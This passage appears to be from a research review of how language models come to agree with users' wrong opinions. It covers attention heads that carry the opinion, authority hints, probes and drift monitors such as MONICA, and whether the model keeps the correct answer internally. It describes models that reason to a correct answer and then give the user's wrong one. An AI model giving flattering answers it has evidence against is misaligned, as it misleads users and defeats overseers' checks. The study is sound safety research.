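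Probes on the heads' outputs showed that the opinion heads encode the option the user named and contain little about the correct one. The retrieval heads encode whatever the model is about to answer, which is the correct option in a neutral run and the user's option in an opinion run. Both groups are poor places to probe for fact verification, because a probe would detect the user's opinion in the opinion heads and the model's verdict in the retrieval heads. Chen and colleagues suspect that the heads Pandey found in common between sycophancy and lying differ from both groups and reflect truthfulness rather than opinion.

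In Llama, the opinion signal is concentrated in very few heads. The analysis used only examples that were initially sycophantic, and replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with their neutral values reduced the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The signal is spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma, where replacing the outputs of ten heads reduced the rate to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

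Switching a head off altogether is a cruder test, because it also removes anything else the head does. Even so, switching off a single head in Llama raised accuracy on opinion prompts by up to 44 points and never lowered accuracy on neutral prompts by more than 6. The largest gains from switching off a single head were 16 points in Mistral and 18 in Gemma.

These opinion heads seem to write a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. A retrieval head's output made the wrong answer from the first question much more probable in the second. An opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, as one would expect if it refers back to something in the original prompt.

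Chen and colleagues also checked whether the same heads matter when the user expresses the opinion differently. The table shows the results for Llama, comparing the first three formats with the standard one, and bare doubt with the second format, in which the user names a wrong option after the model has answered.

| How the user disagrees | Correlation of early heads' effects | Top ten heads in common |
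|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open trivia question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Names a wrong option after the model has answered correctly | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" without offering an alternative | 0.27 | 4 |

In the third format, the user might refer to hydrogen only as the lightest and most abundant element, so the model can't simply be copying a word or letter. The last format, bare doubt, appears to work differently. Several heads specific to it encode the model's original, correct answer, and patching shows that they push the model away from that answer, so Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. The evidence for this format is weaker, because it changed Mistral's answer on only 10.7% of questions and Gemma gave just 12 usable cases, too few to analyse.

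This machinery exists before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B share seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051 on the recovery scale), while the late heads barely changed. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, studied systems in which several models exchange messages. They also found the problem in base models and traced it to attention in layers 14 to 18, but they report that later training partly reduces it. Both studies find that the weakness starts in pretraining, but they disagree about how tuning affects it.

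### How the model comes to pick the wrong option

Registration explains only when an opinion arrives. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) explains much of how the opinion then changes the choice. In its prompts, the user argued for a wrong answer with an appeal to logic, credibility or emotion before listing the options. In the neutral version, the user said they had no preferred answer. Among questions that the four models had answered correctly, the appeals moved 30–55% of answers to the intended wrong option, despite a system instruction to put factual accuracy above agreement.

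In Llama 3 8B, a single attention head in layer 17 had the largest effect. Replacing its output with the neutral version raised the probability of the correct option by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the next most effective head. Sun and colleagues call heads like this decision heads. When they changed only where the head attended and left the information at each token as it was in the persuaded run, the probability rose by 42 points. The head mostly copies whichever option it attends to, so persuasion can change the answer by redirecting its attention.

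An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the last token's vector with the vector of each earlier token. Sun and colleagues approximated this comparison with one direction on each side:

attention score of option j ≈ (u · r_last) × c × (v · r_j)

Here r_last and r_j are the residual-stream vectors of the last token and the option, u and v are fixed directions, and c is treated as a constant. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on v · r_j, which Sun and colleagues call the option-routing feature. The approximation is rough. On the factual questions, it identified 75–80% of the three most attended tokens.

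The feature nevertheless has a strong causal effect. Sun and colleagues removed it from the decision heads' attention computation and then added a large amount back for one option they chose. The models picked that option 56–90% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The same procedure with random directions left the rate at about 25%.

Heads in earlier layers write this feature onto the options after attending to the persuasive text. To test this, Sun and colleagues replaced the wrong answer's name in the appeals with a phrase such as "a person" and ran the models on the edited text. They then patched the outputs of eight earlier heads from these runs into the persuaded runs at the option tokens. In Llama, this raised the probability of the correct option by 38 points, closing 46% of the gap between the two runs. The patch closed 63% of the gap in Gemma 3 12B but only 26% in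 Qwen3 4B, so these heads account for part of the effect.

The decision heads are not specific to sycophancy. Sun and colleagues also tested questions that have no determinate answer until a passage supplies the evidence. For these questions, the same heads were the most influential in Llama and Gemma, and among the top three in the other two models. They seem to select an option based on the context, whether it is misleading or informative. A monitor that flagged every case where a decision head switched options would therefore also flag models that had responded properly to new evidence.

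The order of the prompt limits which of these routes an opinion can take. In Sun and colleagues' prompts, the argument comes before the options, so the option tokens can attend to it. An opinion that comes after the options cannot change the routing feature on those tokens, so it must act through later ones, such as the last token, where Chen and colleagues found its effect. Order also affects behaviour. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it raised sycophancy in all five models, by 2.6 to 9.9 points.

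In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël instead attributes most of the behaviour in ten of eleven models to one feed-forward weight matrix. Weakening the matrix's dominant direction reduced sycophancy, and strengthening it had the opposite effect. This is partly compatible with the attention results, because a feed-forward layer can amplify an opinion but needs attention to carry it from the user's sentence to the last token. Sun and colleagues found much smaller effects from feed-forward layers than from decision heads, but they patched activations on particular prompts, whereas Noël changed the weights for every prompt.

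### Whose opinion it is

Wang and colleagues concluded that models respond to the presence of an opinion and ignore the expertise behind it. In their prompts, users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced practitioners, with descriptions written by GPT-4o. They report that expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model. They also rewrote the introductions in the third person ("they believe"), which lowered agreement by 13.6% on average according to the text and by about 16 points according to the full tables. These are the percentages of answers that matched the wrong opinion:

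| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

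In the first person, expertise made little difference, although Pythia's 7-point increase exceeds the stated maximum. In the third person, all four instruction-tuned models agreed more with an advanced practitioner than with a beginner, by 6 to 11 points. The other three models showed no consistent pattern.

Wang and colleagues attribute their null result to the models not encoding expertise at all. When they projected Llama's last-layer activations onto the directions of greatest variation, the three levels of expertise overlapped and the prompts with no introduction stood apart. But prompts with and without an introduction differ in many ways, and this kind of projection shows that large difference and can easily hide the smaller one between a beginner and an expert.

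*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found a much larger effect of authority. The experiment added a hint after the options in medical licensing questions, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." The hint named the same wrong option regardless of its source. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. Less senior figures had less influence. In Gemma, a chief resident changed 291 answers, a third-year student 117 and a first-year student 68. The exact size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain because the paper says the models had answered these questions correctly, yet gives the baseline as roughly 60%.

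Joswin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the prompts. In theirs, someone else reports the opinion of a persona who holds a recognised position in a hierarchy, in the same field as the question. Wang and colleagues' users described their own competence, which Joswin and colleagues judge was often in an unrelated field. The third-person columns in the table above fit this explanation. Style may matter as well as credentials. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi found in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* that models often treat expert-sounding language as a sign of truth.

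Authority changed the strength of the effect more than where it occurred. Using the logit lens, Joswin and colleagues identified the first layer from which the physician's wrong option stayed at least 0.05 ahead of the correct one in probability. This was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. At that layer, they took the difference between the last token's activations with and without the hint and added it to the neutral run of the same question, which is equivalent to fully patching the last token. This reproduced 63–82% of the changed answers, so most of the hint's influence had reached the last token by that layer, and the rest presumably arrived later.

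Adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7% of answers, no more than a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues conclude that there is no general direction for deferring to authority. However, the hinted letter varies between questions, so averaging would cancel out whatever pointed to a particular letter, even if a common signal for deference remained.

They also trained probes on neutral prompts to predict the correct letter. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28, far below the 25% expected from guessing. On questions where Gemma didn't follow the hint, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Joswin and colleagues interpret this as the correct answer being erased. A simpler explanation is that the probes had learned to predict the letter Gemma was about to give, which is usually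 the correct one on neutral prompts. Such a probe would score close to 0 whenever Gemma changed its answer, even if the correct answer was still represented elsewhere in the activations. In one diabetes case, Gemma wrote out the same correct reasoning with and without the hint, then chose an option that contradicted it.

### Choosing where to put a probe

Chen and colleagues and Joswin and colleagues used different questions and criteria, but they found that the answer appears at the same layer in each of the two models they both studied. Layer numbering may differ by one between papers.

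| Model | Number of layers | Layer where the answer appears | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 17 | Chen and colleagues; Joswin and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 17 (decision head) | Sun and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 18 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 28 | Chen and colleagues; Joswin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 22 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 29 | Joswin and colleagues |

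"Late" can therefore mean just past the middle in Llama and four-fifths of the way through in Qwen, so a layer number that works for one model shouldn't be carried over to another, even as a fraction of depth. These depths describe only where the answer appears. In Llama, the opinion that causes the change is already present at the last token from about layer 12.

Because of this order of events, probing the last token a few layers earlier, before the opinion takes over, does not produce a verdict free of the opinion's influence, at least for multiple-choice questions. Up to about layer 12, the opinion has had little effect on that token, but the model hasn't retrieved an answer either. By layer 17 the model has an answer, which the opinion has already influenced. A true/false claim could behave differently, since the model might represent the claim's truth before it chooses a reply, but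 none of these experiments measured that.

Choosing a different token offers more room to avoid the opinion's influence than choosing a different layer. Marks and Tegmark read their probes at the statement's last token, which a later opinion cannot affect. If the opinion comes first, it can affect that token's representation, much as it affected the option tokens in Sun and colleagues' experiments, so the probe needs testing with the opinion first.

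The layer is usually chosen by its score on plain statements, but this can select a late layer that merely encodes the model's verdict, because such a layer also scores well on them. A better selection set includes framed prompts that the model answers wrongly, some with the opinion before the claim and some with it after. It should also include bare doubt such as "Are you sure?", which acts largely through other attention heads, and prompts that let the model reason before it answers, since the verdict can drift during the reasoning.

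## Shifts that happen while the model writes out its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They run through all their layers for every token they write, so "late" can mean a late layer or a late point in the text. Without reasoning, a user's opinion changes Llama 3.1 8B's preferred answer at about layer 17. When a model reasons first, its preference can also change from sentence to sentence, and each sentence becomes input for the ones after it. Researchers therefore have to choose a position in the text as well as a layer when they use a probe.

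### Finding the sentence that changes the answer

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, searched the reasoning of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for the sentences that commit a model to agreeing with the user. The questions came from school science exams, and each model could answer them correctly more than half the time when asked neutrally. Adding "I think it's X" did not reliably change the answers, so Duszenko preceded each question with a short chat in which the user revealed a worry or a personal stake, then had the user suggest a wrong answer.

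To measure the effect of one sentence, Duszenko cut off the reasoning just before it and let the model finish 20 times, then did the same with the cut just after it:

importance = share of correct answers without the sentence − share of correct answers with it

If 18 of the 20 continuations are correct without the sentence and 6 are correct with it, its importance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A sentence that scores 0.5 or more is a sycophantic anchor, one that scores −0.5 or less is a correct reasoning anchor, and the rest are neutral.

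In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko appended "the answer is:" and measured log[P(correct)/P(distractor)], where the distractor is the user's wrong answer. The value fell from +5.4 to −2.4 at the fifth sentence, which brings up the village. If these are natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to 11 to 1 against it. The next sentence brought the odds back to roughly even, so the mention of the village did not settle the answer on its own.

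In the Llama-based model, sycophantic anchors were most common 5–15% of the way through the reasoning. At least one strong anchor appeared in 87% of responses that ended with the user's answer and 13% of those that ended with the correct answer.

The number of anchors is hard to reconcile with the formula, though. The importances in one response add up to the accuracy before its first sentence minus the accuracy after its last, so their sum cannot exceed 1. Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors but only 360 correct reasoning anchors in 509 responses, and only 101 of those responses ended in agreement. Accuracy would have to fall by half and recover repeatedly, often recovering in steps too small to count as anchors. The reasoning may be that unstable, but the labels may also contain errors, especially because the Llama-based model graded its own answers.

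The method also takes a lot of computation. A later workshop version by Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), also called *Sycophantic Anchors*, reports more than 200,000 generated continuations in total and describes the approach as impractical for live use. A probe would need much less computation if it could recognise anchors from activations alone.

### What a probe on those sentences detects

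Duszenko trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each sentence, using a layer in roughly the last quarter of each model. The probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct reasoning anchors with 74–85% balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes so that guessing scores 50%. They predict how a sentence affects the answer, so a verifier could use them to detect that the model is drifting, but not to determine whether the claim is true.

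The first two columns of the table show how well probes performed at the end of the prompt and at the end of the anchor. The last two compare a probe with a classifier that uses only word frequencies, after Duszenko lowered the importance threshold to 0.2.

| Model | End of prompt | End of anchor | Probe, threshold 0.2 | Word frequencies, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
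| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The probe outperformed the word-frequency classifier by 15.2 points in Llama but did worse by 8.7 points in Falcon. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy in Llama involves an internal change that the text doesn't show. But the word-frequency classifier ignores word order, so a probe could outperform it by encoding what the sentence means, which a careful reader could also work out from the text. A language model reading the same reasoning would be a fairer comparison.

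Falcon combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a separate running memory. Duszenko suggests that the signal is in that memory, where the probe can't read it, and cites probes at layer 34 that scored exactly 50%. But the same paper elsewhere reports 79.3% for layer 34, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Duszenko also trained small neural networks and linear models to predict log[P(correct)/P(distractor)] from the activations. The neural networks explained 74% of the variance in Llama and 48–58% in the other three language models, while the linear models explained 46% in Llama and 14–28% in the others. This log ratio measures the language model's current preference between two answers, which can also be read directly from the output probabilities after appending "the answer is:".

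### Is the outcome settled before the reasoning starts?

Duszenko describes the probe's scores of 55–68% at the end of the prompt as close to chance and concludes that the prompt does not determine whether the model will agree with the user. However, in every model except Llama, the probe already had more than half of its final advantage over chance by then. In Qwen-1.5B, it had 18 of the final 27 percentage points.

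The test is also poorly suited to this question. All the sentences in a response share the same prompt, so a probe at the end of the prompt cannot distinguish an anchor from a neutral sentence in the same response, even if the prompt has already fixed the final answer. A better test would predict the outcome of the whole response. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) comes closer, using probes to predict whether a model's reasoning will rationalise an answer hinted at in the prompt. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all of it.

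Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, followed the preference itself, using a tuned lens. The logit lens can fail because an intermediate layer may represent information differently from the last one. A tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer before applying the unembedding matrix U:

P(ℓ) = softmax( U · (W(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)) )

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the matrix W(ℓ) and the vector b(ℓ) to minimize the KL divergence between the prediction from layer ℓ and the model's final prediction. The lens therefore shows which final answer layer ℓ predicts. It isn't trained to detect a truth value that the final answer doesn't reflect.

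Feng and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to think step by step, then cut the reasoning into ten equal parts. At each cut they inserted "Therefore, the best answer is (" and measured

ΔL = logit of the model's answer under the neutral prompt − logit of the user's answer

A positive ΔL means that the model still favours its original answer, which may itself be wrong.

Under a neutral prompt, ΔL in Qwen stayed near 0 through the early and middle layers, then rose steeply. When the prompt contained an opinion, the final layer favoured the user's answer before the model wrote anything. Even at this stage, prompts that asked for reasoning produced a higher ΔL than prompts that asked for only the answer, so the instruction to reason has some effect by itself.

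During the reasoning, the preference for the user's answer could grow, reverse or appear for the first time. Feng and colleagues conclude that it develops along the way. The curves can't establish this by themselves, because the study grouped the cases by their answers with and without reasoning. A case that begins on the user's side and ends on the other has to cross over somewhere. The sizes of the groups are better evidence. These are the counts for questions with a correct answer, where the user gave an opinion:

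| Model | Followed the user without reasoning | Of these, stopped with reasoning | Resisted the user without reasoning | Of these, gave in with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 228 | 147 (64%) | 1,276 | 89 (7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 352 | 165 (47%) | 762 | 69 (9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 423 | 332 (78%) | 1,188 | 26 (2%) |

Models that resisted the user's opinion without reasoning nearly always resisted it with reasoning too, but when they gave in without reasoning, adding reasoning reversed the outcome about half the time or more. A model's initial leaning is therefore informative but far from decisive, and it is less informative when it favours the user.

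As a further check, Feng and colleagues tracked sparse autoencoder features that they had found by searching for the word "sycophantic". These features faded early when reasoning corrected the answer and persisted when it didn't. But the selection includes features labelled "Democratic" and "fans", and Feng and colleagues present this result only as an illustration.

### A running drift score

If the preference can change at any point, a monitor has to keep checking. *MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built on a linear probe, which reads the average activation of the last five tokens and outputs a "sycophantic drift score" between 0 and 1. The monitor computes this score at three neighbouring layers after every third full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, and raises an alarm if any of the three scores exceeds 0.5. The layers are 21–23 of 32 in DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter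 Llama model and 30–32 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

Hu and colleagues trained the probe on short passages because they could barely separate whole responses, where a few deferential sentences got lost among many ordinary ones. GPT-4o extracted typical passages from the early, middle and late parts of Qwen3-4B's responses to misleading prompts. The positive examples came from responses that adopted the wrong answer, and the negative ones from responses that resisted it. All the prompts contained a misleading cue, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting one. However, only one of the four types of cue was a user's opinion. The others included an answer leaked in the question's metadata.

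On held-out passages prepared in the same way, the monitors for Qwen3-4B identified sycophancy with more than 80% accuracy in the middle and later layers. The other main results come from using the score to control steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the model away from agreement. This combination ranked first or second among five methods on 33 of 48 measures, and gave the most correct answers under misleading cues in six of nine model-dataset pairs. It also beat steering without the monitor in a test on the Llama model, which suggests that the score helps time the steering. None of these figures measures how often the monitor misses a drift or raises a false alarm during live reasoning.

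In one scored example, Qwen3-4B changes its answer several times while reasoning about a question on moral judgements. The prompt includes a Stanford professor's preference for option C. The model reaches B, returns to C because of the professor, considers A or B, and finally answers C. The monitor picks out sentences in which the model defers to the professor. The deference is just as obvious in the text, so examples like this don't show what monitoring the activations adds to reading the text.

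### Which token to read

None of these experiments tracked a truth probe's output during the reasoning, so the choice of which token to probe is based on how the models' preferences shifted. If the claim comes before the opinion, the claim's last token is still the safest place to probe, but a probe there can't detect anything the model works out while reasoning. This may matter little for a fact the model can recall, but more for a claim that takes several steps to check.

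In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much less accurate probes are when applied early, with no opinion for the model to resist. The probes predicted whether the next intermediate answer in a maths solution would be correct. For the Llama-based model, accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points below that peak a tenth of the way through the passage leading to the answer, 10 points below halfway through and 5 points below at 95%.

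A probe applied at the end of the prompt avoids any drift during the reasoning, but an opinion stated earlier in the prompt has already had its effect. The probe's reading at that point is also not reliably less affected than a later one. Feng and colleagues found that, across three models, reasoning removed agreement with the user in 644 cases and introduced it in 184. A verifier that read only the end of the prompt would avoid the drift in the 184 cases but miss the corrections in the 644.

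Once the model has finished reasoning, the best place to read its internal truth signal may be just before it writes its verdict. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged Qwen3-32B up to eight times on questions it had answered correctly. On two multiple-choice sets, about half of the first wrong answers followed reasoning that still reached the correct option. In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?" and the model argued for option C, then answered D. Across all the cases where a wrong answer followed correct reasoning, the correct letter was the most probable next token at the answer position 84% of the time, with an average probability of 0.82.

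That result is puzzling, because a model with those probabilities should rarely write the wrong letter. Random sampling could explain some cases, and the text just before the measured position may have differed from the text that preceded the model's actual answer. Li and colleagues also tried regenerating the answer to match the option reached in the reasoning. On both multiple-choice sets, this made more correct answers wrong than it fixed, which they attribute to the user's wrong option also appearing in the reasoning.

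## Whether the correct verdict survives inside the model

Choosing a good layer and token helps only if something of the correct verdict is still there to read. Researchers disagree about whether it is, partly because they have looked for different things. Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. Its activations could still contain:

- an error signal, meaning any pattern that differs depending on whether the user's statement is true or false
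- the correct answer, "Canberra"
- a correct truth value, meaning that a truth probe trained on other claims still scores this one as false

An error signal, the correct answer and a probe's truth value can each be present without the others. Most people know that Napoleon wasn't born in Norway, but many couldn't name his birthplace. Conversely, "Canberra" may be active only because the prompt mentions Australia's capital, without any comparison with Sydney. An error signal may also lie along a direction that a given probe doesn't measure. A fact verifier needs the probe's truth value, but most of the published evidence concerns error signals and correct answers.

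### Heads that respond to false statements

Pandey's April 2026 study is the largest of an error signal, covering twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft. It uses trivia questions in two kinds of prompt. In the sycophancy prompts, a user says what they believe the answer is and asks "Am I correct?" In the factual prompts, the model must say whether a statement that answers a question is true or false. Both kinds have right-answer and wrong-answer versions, and the two kinds share no questions.

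For each attention head, Pandey averaged what the head adds to the residual stream at the last token and measured the length of the difference:

importance = ‖ average output for wrong answers − average output for right answers ‖

A head whose output is the same in both cases scores 0. Pandey ranked the heads separately for the two kinds of prompt and compared the top K of each list, where K is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Two random lists of this length would share about one head. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so K is 15, and its two lists shared 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma 2 2B, with a median of 67%.

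The overlap depends largely on judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the factual task in Gemma 2 2B with one that involved no such judgement, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. But the heads are not specific to factual correctness. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sycophancy and factual tasks shared 41 of their top 100 sparse autoencoder features, but the sycophancy task also shared 24 with a task about whether film reviews were positive.

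The importance score measures how much a head's output changes, not how the change affects the answer. Pandey therefore also patched heads one at a time in three of the smaller models and ranked them by their effect. The top 15 heads for the two tasks had 10 in common in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The overlap in Llama is more than the 0.2 or so heads expected by chance, but most of its top heads for one task are not top heads for the other.

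A head can also serve two tasks but write in a different direction for each, and the direction matters more for a probe. Pandey compared what the top 20 heads write in the two tasks using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3 8B to 0.81 in Gemma 2 2B, and in five of the six models at least one head wrote in somewhat opposite directions for the two tasks. When users asked for agreement on matters of taste, such as pineapple on pizza, many of the same heads were important, but the overall direction was almost unrelated to the one for factual correctness.

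### Silencing the heads and retraining the model

Pandey then set the output of Gemma 2 2B's 13 shared heads to zero. The model's agreement with wrong beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on the factual task went from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help this model resist a user who is wrong.

The same intervention had the opposite effect in Qwen3 8B. That model had agreed with every wrong belief in the test, and silencing its shared heads cut agreement by 61 percentage points. Its factual accuracy stayed at 50%, but that is no better than guessing on a balanced true/false test, so the model had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

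Gemma's unchanged accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the model detects a wrong belief with the same components it uses for any false statement. If it did, removing the shared heads should have made it worse at judging statements. Pandey's explanation is that the heads are necessary for resisting pressure but not for evaluating facts. If so, other components can evaluate facts, and the shared heads may only pass on the result.

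In another experiment, Pandey compared the signal in Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Meta built both from the same base weights but updated the post-training for 3.3. Pandey also removed from each model the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong beliefs | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads shared among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
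| Rise in agreement after removing the direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

After the training, agreement fell tenfold, but most of the shared heads remained, and removing the direction had a larger effect than before. Pandey concludes that the training masked the mechanism without removing it.

Meta may have changed many other things between the two releases, so Pandey also ran a controlled version, training Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 pairs of replies with one reply in each pair marked as preferred. The preferred reply disagreed with users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right, so a model could not succeed by always disagreeing. Pandey trained control models on the same prompts, with the preferences shuffled at random.

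After the training, agreement with wrong beliefs fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Pandey fitted a probe before and after the training to tell wrong opinions from right ones, and tested it on plain statements. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The shuffled training barely changed it.

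So the error signal persists after training that makes a model less sycophantic. This isn't very surprising, because a model has to detect false beliefs to reject them. Llama 3.3 rejects 96.5% of them, so finding an error signal in it is only weak evidence that the signal is present for the 3.5% it accepts.

### Does the model register the error and agree anyway?

Pandey concludes that the correct verdict does survive. That requires the error signal to be present on prompts where the model agrees with a wrong belief, but most of the measurements don't separate those prompts from the ones where it resists. Gemma 2 2B resisted 72% of wrong beliefs, so the prompts where it resisted could account for the whole average difference in the heads' outputs. The silencing experiment has the same limitation, since the rise in agreement from 28% to 81% must come from prompts where the model had previously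 resisted.

Gaps in Gemma's factual knowledge could also explain the remaining agreement. If it had learned some of the answers in the factual task and guessed the rest with 50% accuracy, its overall accuracy of 69% would mean that it had learned about 38% of them (0.38 + 0.62/2 = 0.69). The wrong beliefs it accepted could then all concern answers it had not learned.

Pandey did separate resisted from accepted prompts in a logit-lens analysis, which tracks the gap between their average readings. In Gemma 2 2B the gap peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and narrowed to 8.9 by the last layer. Pandey interprets this as a correct internal answer that later layers override. But the gap doesn't show what either average was. If the average for resisted prompts went from +14 to +6 and the average for accepted ones from −6 to −3, the gap would narrow from 20 to 9 even though the average for accepted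 prompts favoured agreement throughout. In Llama 3.1 70B the gap was widest at the last layer, so it showed no such narrowing.

The best evidence for Pandey's conclusion comes from testing whether probes transfer. Pandey trained each probe on 100 prompts with a wrong opinion and 100 with a right one, then tested it on 200 plain statements about other facts. The AUROC was 0.83 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.84 for Mistral 7B and 0.85 for Qwen3 8B, but only 0.61 for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

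The Qwen3 8B result is the most informative of these, because that model agreed with all the wrong beliefs in the test. Its probe therefore probably didn't learn to separate prompts the model was about to reject from those it was about to accept. It must have found something else that distinguishes wrong opinions from right ones and carries over to plain statements. This could be a judgement that the user is wrong, or only a measure of how well the answer fits the question. Either would be useful to a verifier, but only the first would justify saying that the model registered an error.

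A fact verifier would normally do the reverse, applying a probe trained on plain claims to framed ones. Pandey acknowledges that Ying and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.59–0.62 when they tested truth probes on sycophancy in chat models. The choice of layer also matters, since the Gemma 2 2B probe scored 0.83 at layer 22 but 0.67 at layer 14. Pandey describes the signal as a diagnostic for alignment research and says a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of roughly 0.9 with few false alarms.

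### Detecting an error and choosing an answer

Other researchers have concluded that the correct answer is lost. Wang and colleagues' lens readings showed no strong preference for the correct option once the prompt opened with a wrong opinion. Joswin and colleagues describe the correct answer as erased, because probes trained on neutral prompts failed wherever a physician's hint had changed the model's answer. Both linear and nonlinear probes failed, which they argue rules out the possibility that the correct answer had moved elsewhere in the activations.

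The probes' failure doesn't show that the correct verdict was erased, because neither kind of probe was trained on activations from hinted prompts. A more flexible probe can fit a more complicated boundary between the classes in its training data, but it can't learn where a hint moves the answer's representation unless those data include hints. To show erasure, Joswin and colleagues would need probes that were trained on hinted prompts and still failed.

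The models' written reasoning gives mixed evidence on whether the correct verdict survives. In the diabetes case described earlier, Gemma 2 9B still reasoned correctly before choosing an option that contradicted its reasoning. In another case, about a newborn whose nappies smelled of caramel, Qwen3 8B correctly linked the smell to maple syrup urine disease under a neutral prompt. After the hint, it attributed the smell to phenylketonuria, which typically causes a musty odour. Nothing in the second explanation suggests that the correct diagnosis had survived.

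Even if the correct option disappears, Pandey could still be right about the error signal. Pandey proposes one answer and asks the model whether it is right, while most of the other studies ask the model to choose among four options. Detecting that "Sydney" is wrong and selecting the letter beside "Canberra" may be separate operations, carried out by different attention heads.

The way models select an option makes this plausible. Sun and colleagues plotted the residual stream in Llama 3 8B just before and just after the main decision head, which copies whichever option it attends to. The four options largely overlapped before the head and formed four clusters after it, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. When persuasion succeeded, a question's representation jumped from the correct option's corner to the persuader's. When it failed, the representation stayed at the correct corner.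 The model could switch this way without losing its information about the options, but the switch doesn't show that the information remains, because the clusters encode which option the head has selected, not which one is true.

Pandey's data also contain signs that detecting an error and responding to it are partly separate. Switching off single late feed-forward layers in Qwen2.5 72B moved the logit margin between agreeing and disagreeing by up to 4.7, but only modestly changed the shared heads' output along the error direction. Something other than the error signal was therefore influencing the verdict.

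If the two processes are separate, an error probe should still detect errors on questions where the lens shows the user's option ranked highest. This explanation fits the evidence but is untested, because none of these studies took both measurements on the same prompts.

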